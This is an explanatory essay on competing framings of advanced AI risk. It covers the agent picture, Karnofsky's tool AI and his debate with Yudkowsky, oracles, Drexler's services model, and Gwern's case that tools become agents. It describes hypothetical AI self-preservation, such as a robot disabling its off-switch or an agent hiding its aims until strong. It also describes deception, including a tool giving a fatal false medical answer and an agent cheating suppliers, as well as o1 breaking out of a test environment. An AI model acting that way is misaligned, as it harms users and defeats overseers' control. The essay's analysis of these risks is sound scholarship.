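# Why some alternative framings of advanced AI risk gained traction while others faded

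## What is the agent picture of AI risk, and what were the alternatives?

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. For most of the field's history, nobody had built the systems that worried its researchers, so they reasoned from framings, which are ideas about what advanced AI will be like and where its danger lies. The choice of framing affects what researchers study. Someone who expects a single machine with its own goal will study how to specify goals, while someone who expects thousands of competing systems may turn to markets and regulation.

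From the 2000s on, the field focused mostly on the agent picture, in which the main danger is a powerful AI agent whose goal conflicts with human interests. As late as June 2023, Critch and Russell (2023) observed in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks had concentrated on a single advanced system with the wrong goals.

### How the agent picture works

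An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about a goal. A utility function is a precise way of writing the goal down: it gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it weighs the utility U of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action *a*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

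EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro built on this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which set out to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose the robot expects 1,000 wins if it keeps running, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off before it has won any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If it disables the switch and loses the time it needs to win ten games, it can expect 990. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function doesn't mention survival. Similar arithmetic favours taking over more computers and resisting any attempt to reprogram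 the robot to play draughts.

Omohundro expected advanced AI to have a utility function for a reason that came from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would find such weaknesses in itself and remove those that took few resources to fix, until it behaved more and more like a textbook rational agent.

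In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the example into two general theses. One, which he called instrumental convergence, was that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) would seek similar means, including self-preservation, protection of their goals against change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued. Bostrom allowed that an agent might not find expansion worthwhile if it lacked technology that made expansion easy, or had rivals as powerful as itself.

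The other is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, whatever the ends are. A superintelligent machine could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't address which ones developers are likely to produce, though Bostrom thought a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build in than human values.

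Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the agent picture in its early years, made one argument about how quickly AI might improve and another about human values. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues took up the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine clever enough to improve itself keeps getting better at doing so. They granted that returns might diminish and that the pace was hard to estimate, but thought an AI with human-like research ability might reach superintelligence before anyone had adequate safety measures. The argument about values appears in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which says that human preferences are complex and fragile, so a goal that captures 90% of them might not secure 90%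 of what people care about.

In the agent picture, developers build an agent and give it a goal. Intelligence does not by itself give the agent good values, and human values are complex, so the goal probably leaves out something important. Whatever the goal is, resources and continued existence help the agent achieve it, so it has reason to acquire resources, protect itself, and look harmless while it is still weak. If it then improves quickly, people lose the ability to stop it. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to calculate pi cooperates with people as long as doing so yields more decimals, and turns on them once it expects to get more by destroying humanity. The machine does this without hatred, and Yudkowsky and colleagues headed their own account "Indifference, Not Malice". Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and critics have disputed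 both of his theses.

### The AI safety community

The people who developed this argument, and most of those who first proposed alternatives, belonged to a small, closely connected community. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2010 he and his co-authors described it as too small to do the necessary research alone; it held annual conferences and invited visiting fellows to draw others in. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

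Some of the same people brought both outside criticism and money to AI safety. On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique on LessWrong titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He declined to recommend the institute to donors, and its leaders answered in the comments. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of AI safety. MIRI (2014) reported that its staff met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei in October 2013 to discuss the organisation's strategy. It described all three as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

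The community widened as AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic set up safety teams. It was still young when *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reported that it had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the large AI conferences, along with interest from philanthropic organisations and industry leaders. According to the paper, the danger that defined the field was an arbitrarily capable agent beyond its designers' control, which is the agent picture.

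Rival ideas came from inside this circle too. The Future of Humanity Institute published Eric Drexler's alternative to the agent picture as a technical report. MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, disputed Yudkowsky's expectation that one AI would suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

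### Five alternatives

Omohundro counted a system as intelligent only if it pursued a goal by acting in the world. Karnofsky objected that this definition of AI assumed the point in dispute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of his essay, describes his alternative, tool AI. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the calculation, the likely consequences and the other options, and lets the user decide whether to act, as Google Maps does with routes.

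When Karnofsky wrote about tool AI, people were already discussing oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle because he thought that people discussing oracles imagined an agent locked in a box, and that a tool had no motive to get out.

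In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, modeled general intelligence as a growing set of bounded, task-focused services rather than a single machine. One of these services develops new services. In this model, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), progress comes from automating research and development, and agents are one kind of product among many.

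The simulator framing dates from September 2022, when a writer using the pseudonym janus posted the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. In it, janus suggested that a language model, a program that learns to predict text, can imitate many characters, including scheming agents, without having a goal of its own.

In the ecosystem view, the danger comes from interactions among many AI systems, firms and states. Critch and Russell cite 2019 work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe on harm without a responsible party. They illustrate the view with the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from various companies together cut the US stock market's value by more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

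### Forecasts, proposals and accounts of harm

These framings are hard to compare because they are different types of claims. Some are forecasts of what kind of AI people will build, some are proposals for what kind people should build, and some are accounts of how harm would come about if certain systems existed. Many framings combine more than one of these types.

Karnofsky made both a forecast and a proposal. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, because practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also advised against building AGI as an agent, because he thought it would be "far more safe" in tool mode. The fact that companies build and sell agents is evidence against the forecast. It doesn't refute the proposal, and may even make it more pressing, since advice against building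 agents matters most when people are about to build them.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) labelled his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". One slide compares agent models with service models, and most of its rows are descriptive. For example, improvement comes from a self-improving agent in the agent models and from automated research in the service models. The last row, where an autonomous AGI is "uniquely valuable" in the agent models and "needlessly risky" in the service models, is a judgement about what is worth building. Drexler's report also has a chapter on the dangers of the services themselves, such as bad actors and addictive applications.

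Oracle AI is almost entirely a proposal. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom could ask how to control an oracle without predicting that any laboratory would build one. The simulator essay was more a description of a type of system that already existed.

The ecosystem view is mainly an account of harm, and it is compatible with very different forecasts. A world that began by following Karnofsky's advice could still end up with the "production web" that Critch and Russell describe. Their story opens with software that only recommends business decisions to managers, much like a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Managers then find they can let it run their staff directly. Firms that insist on human workers fall behind on price, and the automated firms increasingly trade with one another. Eventually people discover that they depend on an industry that is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and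 that they cannot easily switch it off.

The agent picture can be divided the same way, into a forecast, a conditional claim and a proposal. Omohundro made the forecast when he argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on one architecture, that of the rational agent. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the conditional claim. It concerns what agents would do, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a powerful one. The proposal came from the Singularity Institute, which wanted someone to build "Friendly AI", a self-improving agent with reliably benevolent goals, before a less careful project built a self-improving system. Evidence that advanced AI had arrived by some route other than self-improvement would weaken the forecast and might make the proposal irrelevant, but it would not refute Bostrom's claim.

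### What counts as uptake

Uptake is how much people used a framing, whether or not it was right. The weakest of its five signs is discussion, when others respond to the idea, cite it or borrow its vocabulary. The other four are research agendas, when people use the framing to decide which problems to work on; funding, when grants and salaries support work based on it; built systems, when developers make the kind of AI it describes or recommends; and policy, when it shapes laws, standards or companies' own safety rules.

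The signs need not appear together, and built systems need especially careful interpretation. Engineers who have never read about oracle AI can still build a machine that answers questions. Its resemblance to an oracle is then relevant to judging the forecast, but it isn't evidence that the framing influenced anyone.

None of the five shows that a framing is true. People may reasonably study a danger they think unlikely if the stakes are high enough. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued on these grounds that safety plans should allow for human-level AI within a few decades, though they had little confidence it would come that soon. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve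 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. This is indirect evidence on framings, since the study compared safety with ethics and did not cover preprints or forum posts. It does show how safety researchers could share an assumption for years without encountering many people who reject it.

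Commercial success is no better as a test. A company may build agents because customers pay for them, but that doesn't show whether agents are dangerous. Developers may also pass over a safer design because it is slower or costs more, even if no one has found a flaw in the argument for it.

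## What became of the 2012 argument for tool AI?

Karnofsky first set out the idea of tool AI in 2011, a year before his LessWrong essay, in a phone call and a series of emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. They were debating the value of the Singularity Institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and thought the institute's great contribution was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky doubted that its research would still matter by the time advanced AI arrived. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, suspected that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what happened.

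Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out the consequences of different actions couldn't just report them. Three days later he sent Tallinn a two-line program. One line computes a prediction from data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. He thought the program would count as AGI if its prediction method was as good as a human's, ran on better hardware and had more data. He compared it to Google Maps, where a user who dislikes the suggested route can enter another destination or insist on a particular road.

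He called such a system "enormously dangerous" because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world. He thought the danger would come from the owner, and that research on giving machines benevolent goals would be little help against a greedy person who didn't want to use it.

### The program, line by line

Tallinn suspected that a powerful question-answering system would have goals hidden somewhere inside it, such as making its answers as likely as possible to be true. Karnofsky replied with a fuller program and asked which part worried him. It runs as follows:

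1. **Work out what the user wants.** The function `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this needed only a human-level understanding of what people mean.
2. **Take the possible actions one at a time.** The list of actions is fixed in advance.
3. **Predict the outcome.** For each action, `prediction_function` works out what would happen, using a fixed set of data too large for any person to process.
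4. **Score the outcome** with the rule from step 1.
5. **Keep the best action so far.** If the score beats the highest one yet, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it.
6. **Report.** When the list runs out, `report` displays the winning action through an interface like Google Maps, which breaks it into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

This is the same calculation a textbook rational agent makes, except for the last step. If a programmer replaced `report` with an instruction to carry out the action, the program would be an agent.

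Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers could not. Tallinn answered that this was the function that worried him, and later called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept underneath. He said that more computing power would help the system answer a very hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and asked what would guarantee that the calculation had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such effects, since people can think through an action without performing it and computers already apply complicated formulas to data without interfering in the world.

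Tallinn also pointed out that someone could add a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next step and carried it out. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably be easy, but he expected people to hold back until they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn then summarized Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of that combination below 10%, because so many things had to be true together, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. He thought they disagreed mainly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave, and much less about computer science.

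### The 2012 essay

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) argued that a tool and an agent differ only in their second instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise P, so Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" P and saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

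Holden Karnofsky treated the tool as the default picture of AGI mainly because he believed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He also had a tentative intuition that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them.

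Karnofsky cared about the distinction because he expected the institute's plan to fail. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an agent's goal was friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the world depended on it. With a tool, people could look at the predictions, find mistakes and try again. They could even use the tool to test a goal before giving it to an agent.

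Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to collect data. In his design, it would work from the data it had and, if it needed more, explain what to collect and why. The third was that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless people. That may be good advice, but it doesn't defend his forecast, because it doesn't explain why the race would fail to produce agents.

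Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft. He told Karnofsky that he thought the tool argument was wrong, but that it was among the criticisms the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which began by denying that a shift to tools would waste the institute's work. He argued that a tool and an agent would both need a model of the world, and that the designers of either would have to make sure it could pick out "the user" within that model. Thinking that specialists in friendly AI could work only on agents, he wrote, was like thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company sell bananas. This is a reasonable defence of the institute, but it has no bearing on whether developers would build tools or agents, because the skills would be useful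 in either case.

He then went through the program and asked what its short English descriptions left out. No planner can try every possible action. Even a route finder has to skip most routes, and on harder problems the resulting plan depends on the shortcuts as well as the goal. The prediction function troubled him more. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. The brain's ordinary planning ability wasn't enough for this, so people had to study the mathematics of the cube and write new code. A tool that could outdo humanity at such problems would therefore have to do original research and write its own programs, whereas Karnofsky had pictured a formula applied to fixed data.

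Reporting the result is also hard. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. They would have to take the plan on trust, but Karnofsky was relying on their judgement to catch dangerous plans.

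This was the most damaging part of the reply. It showed that "describe the consequences to the user" was an unsolved problem, and that putting a person between the plan and the action doesn't guarantee safety. It did not show that agents were as safe as tools, since an agent has the same difficulties with prediction and then acts on the results. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky said he didn't mean to deny all difference in safety. He argued that getting the mathematics right was not much easier for a tool than for an agent, and that a mistake in it could be deadly whatever people called the system.

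Karnofsky had also complained that the institute had published almost nothing on tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was hardly obvious. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not preferred it, and the leading textbook covered AI risk in three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI, and other researchers favoured other solutions. One commenter countered that two well-known figures, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tool AI was the most likely approach. A survey of preferred solutions can show that the institute was not negligent, but it is poor evidence about what companies will build.

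Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's claim that practically all software works as an adviser. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, cars apply stability control by themselves, factory robots move without approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that gives them advice, he argued, because it is the part they see. These examples undermine Karnofsky's claim, but they are weaker support for the view of advanced AI as an agent, since a car's stability control doesn't compare long-term plans or have a broad goal.

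### The harmful medical answer

Suppose users get tired of plans they can't follow, so the designers tell the tool to prefer reports that people will understand and that turn out to be accurate. The tool now chooses what to say based partly on what will happen afterward. Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show what could go wrong.

A patient might ask a tool AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. An honest report might recommend an expensive treatment that usually works. The tool could instead reply that there is no cure, that the patient will die soon, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will despair on reading this and commit suicide. The death would make the prediction accurate and eliminate the disease at no cost. By the designers' standards, this reply would beat the honest report, even though the tool has no ill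 will towards the patient and has only answered a question.

Other scoring rules also have faults. If the tool scores only how good the outcome is for the user, it may say something false that leads the user to a good one. If it scores the user's happiness, it may try to persuade the user to take drugs.

In the discussion where Viliam_Bur first gave the example, another participant objected that a well-designed tool would find the answer first and then present it, without choosing the presentation for its effects. Karnofsky's program works this way. Its loop scores actions the user might take, and `report` then displays the winner by a fixed routine, so nothing in the program as he wrote it would search for a fatal sentence. The example would apply if the fixed routine proved inadequate and designers started optimising the explanation itself. They might not need to if a simple display can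 explain a plan that its readers aren't clever enough to devise. But the objector recognised that the more precisely he specified what a tool was, the less sure he could be that almost all powerful AI in the near future would fit the description.

Karnofsky tried to make the debate more precise by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full. In a comment on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he imagined a program that would compute the best policy for a workable approximation of AIXI, print it by a fixed method, and answer questions about the policy's effects. The program would have no means of carrying out the policy. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, implement the policy themselves, and automate more of the process only after many successful rounds.

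Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes predictions by combining a vast range of programs, and that nobody would know what those programs represented. Its goals also apply only to its own sensory input, so it couldn't be aimed at anything in the outside world. Even a more readable system would have to decide which effects of a plan to mention. For example, one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, while another might save it. The system could not list every consequence, so it might leave this one out if it didn't know that people valued music.

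Karnofsky accepted that these problems were difficult, but he thought software developers regularly solved problems like them. A person would learn nothing from the raw calculations of Google Maps but can easily check its conclusions on the map. Yudkowsky pointed instead to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its creators had good ways of finding out. AGI did not exist, so neither had evidence about it, and each extrapolated from the software he considered most similar.

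### Was a tool just an oracle?

Part of the confusion came from Karnofsky's choice of words. In May 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of his Google Maps system as a kind of oracle. A year later he insisted that a tool was different. People who discussed oracles, he said, imagined either a hostile agent shut in a box or a machine with a carefully designed goal of giving helpful answers, whereas a tool was supposed to have no goals at all. He thought the goal of giving helpful answers would probably be as hard to design as friendliness itself.

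Participants in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* argued over whether tool AI was a new idea. One said that an oracle had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that only Karnofsky pictured it as a hostile machine in a box. Another thought this missed the point, since Karnofsky was trying to describe a system without a goal. That participant suggested a simple decision procedure in which people would supply the options and say how much they valued each result, and the program would return the best option and stop. The program might recommend replacing its own code with better code, but a person would have to make the change.

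One critic replied that any tool AI able to solve hard, general problems must already have the goal of finding the best action, and that it would escape if it needed more resources and its containment had a flaw. Another called the concept incoherent, arguing that a program restricted to set problems and set methods was just narrow AI, like a route planner. This critic added that a program that knew which consequences mattered to people, and could summarise them, would be as hard to build as friendly AI.

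Beyond the quarrel about names, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed over whether a machine can be very good at answering hard questions without pursuing goals. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had argued that it could not, because an AI needs goals to decide what to think about and which information to gather. Karnofsky found that argument vague and thought ordinary software was evidence against it. Nobody in the discussion had a test that could settle the question.

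Some people accepted the distinction between tools and agents but doubted that it would last in practice. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, a system administrator described letting a script act on its answers once it had been reliable for a while, and eventually leaving it running in the background with as little human input as possible. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* argued that agents would be much more useful than tools for complicated plans involving research and experiments. It also warned that a tool might favour plans that involved consulting it repeatedly, because it would rate a plan as more efficient if it could oversee the work. Gwern later developed the economic side of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

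### Why Karnofsky dropped the objection

In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate of it. He gave his reasons in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

For him, the tool argument had been both an argument about AI and his best guess at why hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He had assumed that experts had a strong counterargument which they weren't bothering to spell out. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive, while the MIRI supporters he spoke to had no good explanation of why AI would be an agent. He concluded that the tool-agent distinction was probably the counterargument the experts had in mind.

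Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of social evidence. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and came to believe that most of their colleagues had never looked closely at the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, found its message much like MIRI's, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally convinced him that there was no hidden counterargument.

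This is good evidence that Karnofsky had misread the experts' silence, but much weaker evidence about whether the distinction between tools and agents matters. If most researchers had hardly thought about the risks, they'd had little reason to consider the distinction. The critics of *Superintelligence* did have a reason, so their failure to mention it is some evidence against its importance. Karnofsky took that failure as a sign that the distinction might not be important at all, which is a lot to infer from what a few critics left out.

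Karnofsky's technical evidence came from two methods that were attracting much excitement at the time. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. He thought this method might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and the results are very hard for people to interpret. That was a problem for a proposal that depended on people inspecting the machine's reasoning. In 2011 he had expected researchers to work out how human prediction operates and write it into a program as distinct steps they could separate and display, but deep learning doesn't require anyone to write those steps.

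Unlike the reaction to Bostrom's book, these developments bear directly on the 2012 forecast, because they made it less likely that the first powerful systems would be transparent advisers. They did not weaken the case for preferring such advisers if people could build them, since an agent whose reasoning nobody can read is worrying. Karnofsky had considered both difficulties in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

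Karnofsky said the most important factor was what he had learned about the experts. The other factors he listed included the technical developments, better management at MIRI, and a higher opinion of the effective altruism community, but not Yudkowsky's reply. He described a gradual shift driven by new observations rather than the discovery of a logical error in his old position, and he allowed that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but also a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

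Open Philanthropy was by then funding research on the risks Karnofsky had once doubted, and the tool argument had lost its best-known advocate. People on LessWrong kept discussing it. In an April 2023 post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one user credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but observed that developers were already turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

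## Would competition turn tools into agents?

Karnofsky's proposal depended on people still wanting only advice from machines that could also act on it. The best-known argument that they wouldn't is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The essay was online under that title by August 2017, and Gwern later updated it to discuss newer systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Gwern argued that agents would displace tools because they are worth more to their users and because being able to choose actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning.

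### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument starts from the premise that customers would often rather have a task done for them than get advice on how to do it. A driver using Google Maps would be happier to get there without driving. Advice about a stock to hold for a few microseconds is useless to a trader, however good it is, because the opportunity is gone before anyone can read it.

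A person who has to approve each step also limits how much a faster machine can help. Gwern used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to make this point. Suppose people take a share h of the time a job needs, and AI speeds up the rest s times. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people's part of a job takes half the original time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.98. If people's part takes a tenth of the original time, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, a speed-up of about 9.2. However fast the AI is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h, where h is the share of the original time taken by people's part.

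| People's share of the time (h) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. If people account for a tenth of the time a job takes, removing them at first saves only 10%. Once the AI does the rest 100 times faster, removing them cuts the remaining time from 10.9% of the original to 0.9%, which makes the job about twelve times faster. At that point a firm might accept an AI that is worse than a person in several other ways.

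People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern's military example was the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose decisions people would audit afterwards.

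Gwern acknowledged that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the shift. The arithmetic also assumes that every decision waits for a person. Suppose the person who used to take half the time now reviews only one decision in fifty. The average job then takes 0.01 of the original time for review and 0.005 for the rest, a total of 0.015, so it runs about 67 times faster. The firm keeps some supervision and most of the gain in speed, but its system now makes 98% of decisions without approval, so it is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

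### How choosing helps a system learn

Gwern considered the argument about intelligence more important. Building and running a neural network involves many choices that people once made in advance, and networks often perform better when an algorithm makes them instead. Attention mechanisms, for example, let a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of an input. Other methods let it control how long it works on a problem, or search for a better network design.

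A program that chooses which examples to learn from can need far fewer of them. Suppose it must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With examples picked at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to find the point to within an error of ε, or about 1,000 for an error of 0.001. If it picks its own examples, it can halve the remaining interval each time by testing the middle. That takes about log₂(1/ε) examples, or about ten in this case. Gwern cites results of this kind from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

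A system can get some information only by trying things. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Learning from a fixed set of data is harder for a robot arm, because random movements almost never grip an object and so provide almost no successful examples. The arm can improve by repeatedly testing its best attempt.

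These examples involve different kinds of action. A network that chooses its next training example can't spend money or send email, and a person could still approve everything it recommends. AlphaGo explored new moves without affecting anything outside a computer. Only the robot arm has to act in the physical world, and for many such questions people could run the experiments a tool suggested, though more slowly, as Amdahl's law describes. So this half of the argument makes a good case for letting algorithms control their own learning, but a weaker one for letting them act in the world without permission.

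GPT-3 complicates both sides' arguments. It learned by predicting a fixed collection of text, without gathering data or acting on anything, yet it became far more versatile than AlphaGo. This counts against the idea that systems trained this way must fall behind. But Gwern had considered the risk of a tool developing dangerous planning internally to be mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents. Training by prediction may produce a system that behaves as a tool until someone connects it to other software and tells it to act, as companies began doing in 2023.

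The forum post *Tools want to become agents* reached a similar conclusion without relying on competition. When someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan should make good use of available resources such as money, energy and influence. The tool is also a resource, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent, which happens if the user follows the advice.

### The superset proof

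Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match the best tool, and it can do better where acting helps.

The proof can be written in terms of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let T be the set of policies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and J(π) the score of policy π. Every policy in T is also in A, so

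max J(π) over A ≥ max J(π) over T

This is correct, but it doesn't rule out agents and tools performing equally well. It also compares the best policies that exist, and training may not find them. An agent has more policies to search through, so with the same data and computing power it may end up with a worse one than a tool would. Gwern recognised this and added the conditions that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

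The score J matters even more for safety. In a hypothetical company that judges its purchasing system by the money it saves, the best tool saves $10 million a year. The best agent saves $12 million by deceiving suppliers, which does $5 million of damage that the company doesn't count. The agent scores higher on the company's measure, but its net benefit is only $7 million once the damage is included. If J did include the damage, the agent could fall back on the tool's policy and would again do at least as well as the tool. The proof can therefore support a claim about safety only if someone has already written down the right goal, and the agent picture starts from the difficulty of doing that.

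It also assumes that everyone treats tools and agents alike. A hospital might give its patient records to a program that cannot send anything out but withhold them from an agent, and the tool could then give better answers because it had better data.

Writers on AI risk nevertheless found Gwern's overall case persuasive. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, endorses it and calls it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. The model took unexpected steps, but towards a task people had set, so the episode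 supports the claim that agent-like behaviour can appear without developers intending it more than the claim that a model would adopt a goal of its own.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect competition to favour human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It presents AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

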